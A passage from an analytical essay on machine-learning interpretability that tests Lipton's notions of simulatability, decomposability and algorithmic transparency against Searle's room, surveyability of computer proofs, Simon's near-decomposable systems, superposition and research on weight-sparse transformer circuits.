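These results allow a rough estimate of how large a model a person can simulate. Assume that she has an hour, takes five seconds over each step, and does every step twice. She can complete about 350 steps, allowing for repeats when the two results differ. If her error rate is 1% and her mistakes are independent, she has about a 97% chance of finishing without an uncorrected mistake, and even at 3% she has about a 73% chance.

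The five-second figure is only an assumption, but the experiments suggest it is not far off. Piltaver and colleagues' participants took 17.8 seconds on average to classify an animal, and no route had more than seven tests, so they averaged at least 2.5 seconds per test. Multiplying decimals by hand would take most people longer than five seconds, though a calculator would help.

How large a model fits into 350 steps depends on its type:

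| Type of model | Limit on one prediction | Size of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model or point score | about 175 terms | about 175 weights |
| Network with ten inputs and one hidden layer | 15 hidden units | 181 parameters |
| Forest of depth-10 trees | about 30 trees | about 31,000 tests |
| Single balanced tree | no practical limit on depth | over a million tests at depth 20 |

For a linear model, the budget is far above both the two variables that Honegger allowed and what Slack and colleagues' participants could manage, so it applies to a careful person who understands the task and has a reason to get it right. For a single tree, the number of steps hardly matters, because the person would run out of space to store the printed tree well before she ran out of time. A tree of depth 20 would need about 21,000 pages at fifty tests per page.

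If she has kept her worksheet, she can sometimes answer a what-if question without another full run. In the network with ten inputs and 15 hidden units, a full run takes 345 steps. If only one input changes, she can adjust each hidden unit's total instead of recalculating it, which takes 15 multiplications and 15 additions. She then clips the 15 results and works out the output, for a total of about 75 steps. With a tree, she can start again from the first test on her route that uses the changed input. Both methods require somewhere to write the new numbers, and the what-if pages in Slack and colleagues' experiment had no space for them.

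## Whether carrying out every step amounts to understanding

A person who can fill in the worksheet for any input meets Lipton's demand for simulatability, but she might still understand very little about the model. Someone else might understand the model well without being able to carry out the steps.

### Searle's room

The best-known case of execution without understanding is a thought experiment in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which characters to send out in response to the ones that come in. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the writing includes a story and some questions about it, and the characters he sends out are the answers. He gets so good at this that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a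 native speaker's. If the story is about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, Searle can correctly answer that the man didn't eat it, without knowing that the story has a hamburger in it.

Searle was attacking the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands stories. This section relies only on his narrower point that a person can follow every rule and always get the right output without knowing what it is about. A clerk using a CHADS₂ sheet with the labels removed could add up the points for boxes A to E and report 8.5% without knowing that the figure is a risk of stroke.

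The comparison isn't perfect, because Searle fails to understand Chinese, while an auditor wants to understand the model, which corresponds to the rules. Searle understands each rule, since the rules are in English. But he couldn't say what they achieve together, or which of them deal with unpaid bills.

One reply, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the system as a whole understands the story. The system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper, the pencils and the stock of Chinese symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

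An auditor needs to understand the model herself, so she can leave open whether a man and some paper can jointly understand anything. Searle's answer matters more to her because it bears on the argument from working memory, according to which a person must hold the whole model in her head to understand it. The man who has memorised the rules has everything in his head, but if Searle is right, he understands no more than he did with the ledger in front of him. In that case, memorising a model wouldn't be enough to understand it, even if it were necessary.

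### Proofs that nobody can check by hand

Mathematicians faced a real case of this kind with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Any such map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list, but a map that contains one of these arrangements can't be the smallest. The list has more than a thousand arrangements, too many to check in practice without a computer.

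*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) traces the dispute that followed. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that people can check traditional proofs, which he called surveyable, but couldn't check the computer proof. In his view, mathematicians had relied on a machine as scientists rely on an instrument, so the theorem rested partly on an experiment. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof, since a proof too complicated for someone to follow is still a proof. Detlefsen and Luker thought that long calculations had always had an empirical side, whether people or machines did them. Appel recalled that at an early talk about the proof, people over 40 couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under 40 couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct. The younger group's doubt was reasonable,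 because mistakes accumulate quickly in calculations that long.

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for verifying it step by step. Lipton's definition of simulatability combines the same two ideas. *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (Bassler, 2006) separates them by distinguishing local from global surveyability. As Secco and Pereira explain it, a proof is locally surveyable if people can check each step, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why the steps suffice to prove the theorem.

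Hamami and Morris (2023) argue in *Understanding in Mathematics* that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, including the reasoning that led its author to each part. One of their examples is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, it equals 2k for some k, and the expression becomes 2(2k² + 3k). If n is odd, it equals 2k + 1, and the expression becomes 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Anyone who can multiply out brackets can check both lines. To understand the proof, a reader also has to see why its author treated even and odd numbers separately, and be able to arrive at that choice herself. She could then prove that n² + 5n is always even, which a reader who had only checked the algebra might not be able to do.

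A correct proof can leave even experts unsatisfied. More than twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) notes that mathematicians may keep looking for another proof when the existing one is too convoluted or doesn't show why the theorem is true.

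Checking one of a model's predictions is like checking a proof locally, and knowing how the model treats people in general is closer to surveying a proof globally. But checking every step achieves less with a model, because a complete check of a prediction establishes only one output for one input, while a complete check of the four-colour proof would establish the theorem for every map. To learn something general about the model, a person has to run many inputs or prove a general statement about it, perhaps with a computer to check the proof.

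Hamami and Morris's account also fits some models better than others. People chose the items in CHADS₂, so a doctor can try to reconstruct their reasons for including each one. A neural network's parameters come from training, which searches for values that give a small loss, and there may be no plan behind them for a reader to reconstruct.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about computer simulations of things like the climate. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) discusses Paul Humphreys's influential definition, under which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. A printed tree is epistemically opaque to someone who hasn't read it. A language model with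 seven billion parameters is presumably essentially opaque to everyone, since nobody could compute even one word of its output by hand in a lifetime.

Beisbart objects that the definition doesn't settle which elements are relevant. Scientists can often know all the large stages of a computation, so if those are the relevant elements, the simulation isn't opaque. There are far too many single additions to know, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. The depth-10 tree has the same ambiguity, since only ten of its 1,023 tests matter for any one decision.

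Beisbart's main objection would hold even if everyone agreed on the elements. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's computations and has checked that they are correct. Susan may know that a variable was above 1 at some step, and know the values of that variable and two others one step earlier, without realising that those earlier values are the reason. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. Beisbart therefore proposes a broader definition: a method is opaque to the extent that it is difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

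Researchers who study neural networks are in a position rather like Susan's, except that they have access to every step but haven't checked them all. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write that they can inspect every weight and operation of a trained network but can't say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to those weights and operations. Researchers have since developed many methods for studying the internals of networks, but a survey of these methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still concludes that we do not understand how neural networks work.

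One might object that Susan could find out what would have happened by redoing the calculation with a different number. Beisbart considers a version of this objection in which scientists rerun a simulation on a computer, and replies that the computing time required shows how hard the inference is. One of his examples is a climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. By a figure he cites, a low-resolution version of this model took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month, so those 110 years would take about 220 days. His reply is convincing for climate models but weak for small models, since a person can redo the small network's 21 steps in under two minutes.

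### Models that outperform people

*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a post on an internet forum, raises a different problem for Lipton's definition. It argues that if a person can simulate a model, the model can't perform better than people do. Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose a move by trying out many possible continuations. A person who could simulate such a program could beat it by doing what it does. But people can't beat a powerful one, so it isn't simulatable, even though people understand how the search works.

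The argument doesn't distinguish what people can do unaided from what they can do by following instructions. Lillicrap and Kording mention that three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at noughts and crosses, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. A child who usually loses could follow the rules from a card and never lose again. In the same way, a person with enough paper and time could carry out a tree search by hand and play as well as a program running it, far better than she could unaided.

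The obstacle is time. If the program tries out 1,000 continuations of 100 moves each, and she needs five seconds per move, she would take nearly six days without a break to choose a single move. A weak program with the same number of steps would take just as long. A network with 345 steps per prediction could still be simulated in an hour even if it predicted loan defaults better than any banker.

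The objection may still be right about many models in practice, because high performance often requires a long model. Lillicrap and Kording point out that nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position in Go, and that simpler approximations tend to perform poorly in complex domains.

Someone can also understand tree search without ever having carried it out. She can explain how the method chooses a move, but her understanding is limited because she usually can't say which move it will choose.

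To allow for such cases, the post proposes a second test, theory simulatability. A person studies the algorithm for a few hours and then has to operate it with a pen and blank paper. She can take as long as she needs but can no longer consult the description. That restriction is meant to stop her from copying a large table of weights, so she has to work out how the algorithm makes decisions. Tree search passes because its procedure is short, and a typical neural network fails.

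Among small models, this test partly measures memory. A person could memorise the small network's thirteen parameters and pass without knowing anything about its general behaviour. She would probably fail with a depth-10 tree learned from hospital records, even if she knew what every split meant and could explain any prediction with the page in front of her. Taking the page away again limits model size to what she can memorise or summarise. Letting her keep the page and asking her questions that a single run can't answer would better test whether she understands the model.

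### Signs of understanding beyond execution

Beisbart borrows from Hills (2016) a list of abilities involved in understanding why something is so. The list includes explaining a result in one's own words, saying what would follow if the facts were slightly different, and working back from a different result to what would have produced it.

What-if questions test the second of these abilities, and paper helps a lot with them. In the small network, the inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 give y = 6. If x₁ rises to 2.5, a person can rerun the network and get 6.5, but then she has only executed it again. She shows more understanding if she sees that the same units stay active, so y = 9 + x₁ − 5x₂ still applies and the output must rise by 0.5. The difference is clearer when she has to find an x₁ that gives y = 7. She can use the formula to get x₁ = 3, whereas someone who can only execute the network has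 to try one value after another. An examiner could tell the two apart by limiting the time or the number of runs. Slack and colleagues' participants did no better than guessing on such questions about networks, but they had no boxes for new calculations.

Running a model many times can teach a person how it responds. Beisbart accepts this for simulations, but thinks scientists mostly learn the direction of an effect this way, such as whether rainfall goes up, and rarely its exact size.

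It is harder to predict what a model does to a whole class of inputs by carrying out its steps. Suppose someone asks whether raising x₂ can ever raise the small network's output. No number of runs can rule this out, because there are infinitely many inputs. But raising x₂ can only lower each of h₁ and h₃ or leave it at zero, and both count positively in the output. It can only raise h₂ or leave it at zero, and h₂ counts negatively. So the output never rises. A reader can work this out from the signs of six parameters without computing a single prediction. Paper helps her keep track of the signs, but she has to realize for herself that she should look at them.

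Reading a network's weights without running it may reveal less when the network is larger. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an experiment in which the language model Astra received about 17,000 weights from networks for simple games but could not run them. Astra reliably worked out the layout of the games but missed some of the mechanics, such as which action whacks a mole in Whac-A-Mole. Running the network a few times might have identified that action, so execution can supply facts that a reader misses.

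Asking a person to find a planted fault tests whether she knows what the model should look like. Suppose someone changes the threshold in row 862 of the printed depth-10 tree from 701 to 710. This affects only the input x = 701, which now ends up in class 4 instead of class 5. A person who runs a hundred different inputs has about a one in ten chance of including this one. Even then, following every step correctly gives her class 4, and she won't notice anything wrong unless she already knows the right class.

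A reader who has noticed that the last 512 thresholds are the odd numbers in order will find the mistake by reading down the page, because 710 is even and comes between 699 and 703. Paper is almost essential, since few people could compare hundreds of thresholds from memory. But paper helps only if she has some idea of what to expect. The thresholds in a tree learned from hospital records follow no such pattern, so she has to rely on what the tests mean. She might spot a blood pressure threshold of 1,400 as a misprint for 140, but only if the row is labeled as blood pressure.

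## Decomposability and the limits on parts and their connections

Decomposability is Lipton's requirement that every input, parameter and calculation in a model have an intuitive explanation, so labels such as "blood pressure" matter. A test in a decision tree might correspond to a plain description such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A weight in a linear model might express how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome.

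Decomposability requires the inputs to be meaningful, which rules out some models that are easy to run. Suppose a bank's linear model has a feature called V17, which is the logarithm of an applicant's income multiplied by the square root of the age of her oldest account. Anyone with a calculator can work out V17 and multiply it by its weight, so the model is simulatable. But few people could say what it means for V17 to have a weight of 0.4. The clerk with the unlabelled CHADS₂ sheet has the same problem.

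A model can also be decomposable without being simulatable. A linear model with 10,000 clearly labelled features needs 20,000 steps per prediction, which would take a person about 28 hours at five seconds per step. Yet a reader can look up any feature and see how its weight affects the prediction.

Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. So a network may have clearer inputs than a linear model that does the same job, even though the network's parameters are much harder to explain.

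### How parts and connections add up

Decomposability doesn't directly limit the number of parts, because a reader with the model on paper can study one part, write down what it does and go on to the next. She has to keep only one part and its connections in mind at a time. In CHADS₂, these are an item and its points. In the network with 100 inputs and 500 hidden units, they are a unit with 100 incoming weights, a constant and an outgoing weight, which is far too much to keep in mind unless she finds a pattern in the weights. The academics in Halford's study did no better than chance when five variables interacted in a bar graph, so a reader probably can't understand a part just by looking at it if its effect depends on four or more others.

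A model's total size is limited only by reading time, which depends heavily on how many connections matter. A model that adds up 30 separate terms has 30 things to read. If any two terms may interact, there are also 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. At one minute each, the terms take half an hour, and the terms and pairs together take 7 hours and 45 minutes. With 1,000 terms, the terms take about 17 hours, but the 499,500 pairs take more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

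A decomposable model therefore needs a strict limit on how many connections each part has and a much looser limit on the number of parts. Virgolin and colleagues' survey is consistent with this, since nesting lowered people's scores much more than extra terms did.

### Systems that almost come apart

In many large systems, most pairs of parts hardly affect each other. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962), who later studied the pulley problem with Larkin, calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible.

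His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those within each room reach almost the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their overall temperatures. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

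The reader of a model can save time in the same way. Suppose thirty features fall into six groups of five, and each group affects the others only through a subtotal. The reader then has to study only the pairs within each group and the pairs of subtotals. Rudin and colleagues' loan model, which combines several smaller models, has roughly this form.

| Which terms interact | Terms | Pairs | Time at one minute each |
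|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 minutes |
| Terms in the same group of five, and the six subtotals | 30 | 60 + 15 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Any two | 30 | 435 | 7 hours 45 minutes |

This shortcut fails when strong connections cross the boundaries between groups. Simon's example is consumer spending, which is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy. The shortcut can also fail when many weak connections add up. If a unit has 1,000 links to other groups and each shifts its value by 0.01, together they can shift it by 10. Simon's theory is about systems that change over time, whereas a trained model computes its output in a fixed series of steps. A connection that makes no visible difference to most outputs may still change the result for a case close to a cut-off.

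Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but common in nature, because complex things evolve much faster when they can form from stable smaller ones. There is no obvious reason to expect near decomposability to be common in trained models, since training searches for a small loss however strongly the parts interact. He also warned that we might not understand complex systems without this structure, because analysing them would exceed our capacities of "memory or computation". Writing things down helps with memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of interactions a reader has to work out.

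### Plain parts with a surprising result

Even two very simple parts can be misleading if they interact strongly. Consider this network with two hidden units:

y = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The relu here is the same clipping step as in the small network. When each input is 0 or 1, the first unit counts the ones, and the second is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | First unit | Second unit | y |
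|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function known as exclusive-or. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output if x₂ is 0 and lowers it if x₂ is 1. If x₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 0.5 whatever x₁ is, so a reader who studies x₁ by itself will conclude that it has no effect.

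With two units, a careful reader can still combine their descriptions into one rule, which is to count the ones and subtract two if there are two of them. This gets harder with more units. Suppose a network has thirty inputs and thirty hidden units, and each unit adds up all the inputs and subtracts its own constant, from 0 to 29, before clipping. With output weights of 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on, the output is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. That short rule describes the whole network, but it doesn't appear in the description of any unit, even though each unit is about as simple as before. Changing any single input flips the output, so someone who knows only 29 of the inputs can do no better than guess.

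Simon uses a safe to show how much easier a problem becomes when one can solve it part by part. A safe with ten dials and 100 settings per dial takes an average of fifty billion billion attempts to open by trial and error. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar needs only about 500 attempts, because he can set each dial separately. An exclusive-or network gives no comparable feedback to a reader who studies its inputs one at a time.

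### A weight that changes sign

Linear models have no interactions, but their weights can still mislead a reader who looks at them one by one. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Some made-up figures for 2,000 people show how this happens:

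| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Under 65 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both age groups. But older people are more likely to get flu and more likely to get vaccinated, so vaccinated people have more flu overall. A linear model with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +1.2 percentage points. If the modeller adds age group as a second feature, the weight on vaccination changes to −6 points.

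Both weights describe the data correctly, but only a reader who knows which other features are in the model can interpret them. Molnar's negative weight for the number of rooms is a similar case. So even in a linear model, a parameter doesn't quite have an explanation of its own. The explanation has to include "given the other features", which in a model with thirty features means twenty-nine others.

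### One curve for each feature

Generalised additive models come closest to meeting the demand. They have the form

y = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

where c is a constant and each f is a curve that depends on one feature. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, and in CHADS₂ every curve is a single step. A general additive model also allows bends. For example, a risk might stay flat until the age of 50, rise slowly until 70 and then climb steeply. A formula for such a curve could be long, but a reader can take in its shape from a graph.

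Thirty features need thirty graphs, but the reader needs only one of them to work out what a change in one feature does. If a patient's age goes from 60 to 70, the total changes by f(70) − f(60), whatever her other features are. The reader can answer many what-if questions this way, which she could not do with the small network or a deep tree.

This applies to the total, but not necessarily to the final prediction. In CHADS₂, the first point raises the risk of stroke by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.9% to 2.8%, and the sixth raises it by 5.7 percentage points, from 12.5% to 18.2%. To work out how much diabetes adds to a patient's risk, a reader therefore needs the patient's total score as well as the points for diabetes.

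An additive model also can't represent exclusive-or, whatever the shape of its curves. Exclusive-or outputs 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the outputs sum to 0 in the first two cases and 2 in the other two. In an additive model these sums must be equal, because both are f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). A modeller can fix this by adding a term for the pair of inputs, which the reader can study as a small table or a surface. A few such terms are manageable, but adding one for every pair would leave the reader with all 435 pairs again.

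Clear parts make it easier to notice an odd pattern in a model, though not necessarily to explain it. Lipton describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real. These patients died less often because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. In an additive model, asthma would have its own graph, and a doctor would probably notice that it showed asthma lowering the risk. To find out why, she would need to know how the hospital treats asthma patients, which the model doesn't include.

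### Why single weights in ordinary networks mislead

Each unit between a neural network's inputs and outputs often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, untangled network with few connections.

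In a made-up example, two numbers, a and b, store three facts about a text. The pair (1, 0) means that the text is in French, (0, 1) that it contains a date, and (−1, −1) that it is a quotation. Later units can recover the three facts as relu(a), relu(b) and relu(−(a + b)/2). They do so exactly when only one fact is true. But for a French quotation the two pairs add up to (0, −1), so the unit for French gives 0 and the unit for quotations gives only 0.5. The scheme is useful if French quotations are rare.

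It also makes the value of *a* hard to interpret. A value of 1 suggests French and −1 suggests a quotation, while 0 could mean neither or both. Any weight that multiplies *a* therefore affects both French texts and quotations, even if only one of them is relevant to the next unit.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such side effects in a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The model had one layer and 2.9 million parameters, and predicted text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They multiplied its matrices together to get the direct effect of each unit on another, which they call a virtual weight. The token "IN" is followed by "E" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, but the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.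 Whenever that weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse.

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a reader can't find the important ones by picking the largest. Some large weights do mean what they seem to, though. For example, the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text connected it to pieces of Chinese characters.

Writing out every connection separately turned the 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues could remove the 85% with the least effect on the output while raising the loss by less than 0.1, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. The remaining 50 million or so weights would take a person 94 years to read at one a minute, day and night.

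A better choice of parts might reduce this number, and Turner and colleagues think looking for one is the most promising way forward. Many researchers have replaced neurons with units found by sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to pick out more readable features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that many ordinary neurons are just as suitable for a sparse description. This is encouraging for people who want to read neurons, but it doesn't make the individual weights between them easier to read.

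### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to have few connections, rather than untangling a finished network. They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell from 100% over the first half of training, reaching about 0.1% in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many units.

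They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. A pruning algorithm learned which units, or nodes, to keep, trading off task errors against circuit size. It froze all other nodes at their average values. The edges of the circuit are the nonzero weights that connect the nodes that were kept.

The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

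Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these tasks because they looked simple.

| Task | Circuit as described | All connections of its main parts to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41 |
| Close a list with one bracket or two | 7 nodes, 4 edges | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description |
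| Track whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 channels in two attention heads | 100 |

The quotation mark circuit is easy to follow. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

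The list circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list with only one bracket. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. They also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. The description of the parts let them predict the model's behavior on inputs they had never run, which a trace of one prediction would not allow.

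But the last column of the table shows how much these descriptions leave out. The quotation mark circuit uses 9 of its parts' 41 connections, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They doubt this for the list circuit, whose description covers very few of the 1,500 connections. A reader may understand what a part does in one task without knowing what it does the rest of the time.

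Pruning can suggest a role that a part doesn't have. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) studied models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which "when rita went to the woods," should be followed by "when", but the same text with Leo's name should be followed by "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a sensible task about pronouns. In other circuits, some nodes had a clear role after pruning but a different one in the full model.

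Drori blames the pruning method rather than the sparse training. Part of the problem may be that Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

Sparse models are also hard to scale. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, which a member of the team calls a "terrible cost" in the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Gao and colleagues found that larger models gave a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but say it remains a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Reading ten million weights at one a minute, without a break, would take 19 years. Gao and colleagues also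 expect complex behaviour in more capable models to need extremely large circuits, and accept that some of it may have no simple description.

Explaining the dense models that people already have would be more useful. In a preliminary test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal from a double to a single quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to extract circuits from dense transformers more efficiently by decomposing their weights.

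### A rule for each weight

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but decomposability requires an explanation that holds for all inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for such explanations one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text and noted where its predictions changed most. They showed these places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short piece of code that returns yes or no for every token. One successful rule checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

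To score a rule, the researchers restored the removed weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 100 units. If restoring it where the rule applies brings the increase down to 10, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else brings the increase down only to 95, just 5% of the effect is recovered outside the rule. The score is the lower of 90% and 95% (100% − 5%), so 90%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes rules such as "always", which would account for the whole effect without explaining anything.

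A rule might still fit only the text given to the language model, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the best rule for each weight on new text. The strictest measure, the robust rate, required the rule's average score across ten separate samples to pass reliably.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
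| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first model comes from Gao and colleagues and the next two from Drori. The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights that the researchers sampled from one type of layer. The gap between sparse and dense models is large, and it widened as the tests became stricter. It also persisted when the researchers used other language models to write the rules, although the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the robust rates.

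Even in the best model, 85% of the sampled weights had no rule that passed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but this includes parameters set to zero, which make up about 99% of the first model and have nothing to explain. The method did better on weights with a large effect on the loss, about a quarter of which had robust rules.

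Some of the failures may come from the kind of rule allowed, which checks nearby tokens and can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the quotation mark circuit, the best rule about the current token alone scored −0.98, because you can't tell from that token whether a string is still open. A rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83.

Rules for single weights can also show differences that a description of the whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine nonzero input weights distinguish between numbers with one, two and three digits, among other things. This is about as favourable a case for decomposability as a neural network is likely to offer, because nine weights and their rules are few enough to read together.

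However, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rule about "import" and "from", for example, leaves out which predictions the weight makes more or less likely. In the exclusive-or network, removing the first unit's output weight changes the result when at least one input is 1, and removing the second unit's changes it when both are. These two rules are short and have no exceptions, but they would also be true if the second weight were +1 instead of −2. A reader who has only the rules therefore can't tell whether the output for (1, 1) is 0 or 3.

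Reading the rules would also take a long time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim put the number of nonzero weights in a sparse transformer at tens of thousands. If a person spent one minute reading the rule for each weight, 50,000 weights would take about 833 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work. At the best robust rate, she would have reliable rules for about 7,500 of them. She could read those rules in 125 hours, but would still have to work out how those weights combine.

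## Algorithmic transparency as a demand on the training method

Algorithmic transparency concerns the algorithm that produced a model's weights, so it doesn't require anyone to read the weights themselves. Lipton illustrates it with linear models. People understand the shape of a linear model's error surface, which plots the loss for every possible set of parameters. They can also prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on a dataset nobody has seen yet. Lipton suggests that this may give some confidence in a model that is retrained automatically as new data come in.

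Suppose a bank refits its loan model every night. If training provably converges to a unique solution, anyone who repeats last night's run on the same data gets the same model, so an applicant can't have been refused because of an unlucky random number. Bad data could still have caused the refusal, because training would converge to a unique solution even if someone had entered half of the incomes in cents instead of dollars.

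### Two definitions with different verdicts

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta et al., 2019) defines algorithmic transparency differently, as the user's ability to understand how a model produces any given output from its input. This definition concerns the finished model, whereas Lipton's concerns its training.

The survey nevertheless borrows the argument about the error surface, counting linear models as transparent because people can reason about their error surface and so understand how the models will act in every situation. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the error surface relates the loss to the parameters. Someone who knows that it has a single lowest point still has to look at the parameters there to find out how the model treats an applicant.

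Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also treat the three demands as nested, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, they are separate. For example, a doctor with the printed sheet can simulate CHADS₂, but there is no learning algorithm to understand because experts chose its points.

The same model can meet one definition and fail the other. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that has the widest possible margin on either side. According to the survey, it meets none of the three demands. But standard training for a support vector machine minimises a bowl-shaped loss that includes a squared penalty on the weights, so the best weights are unique.

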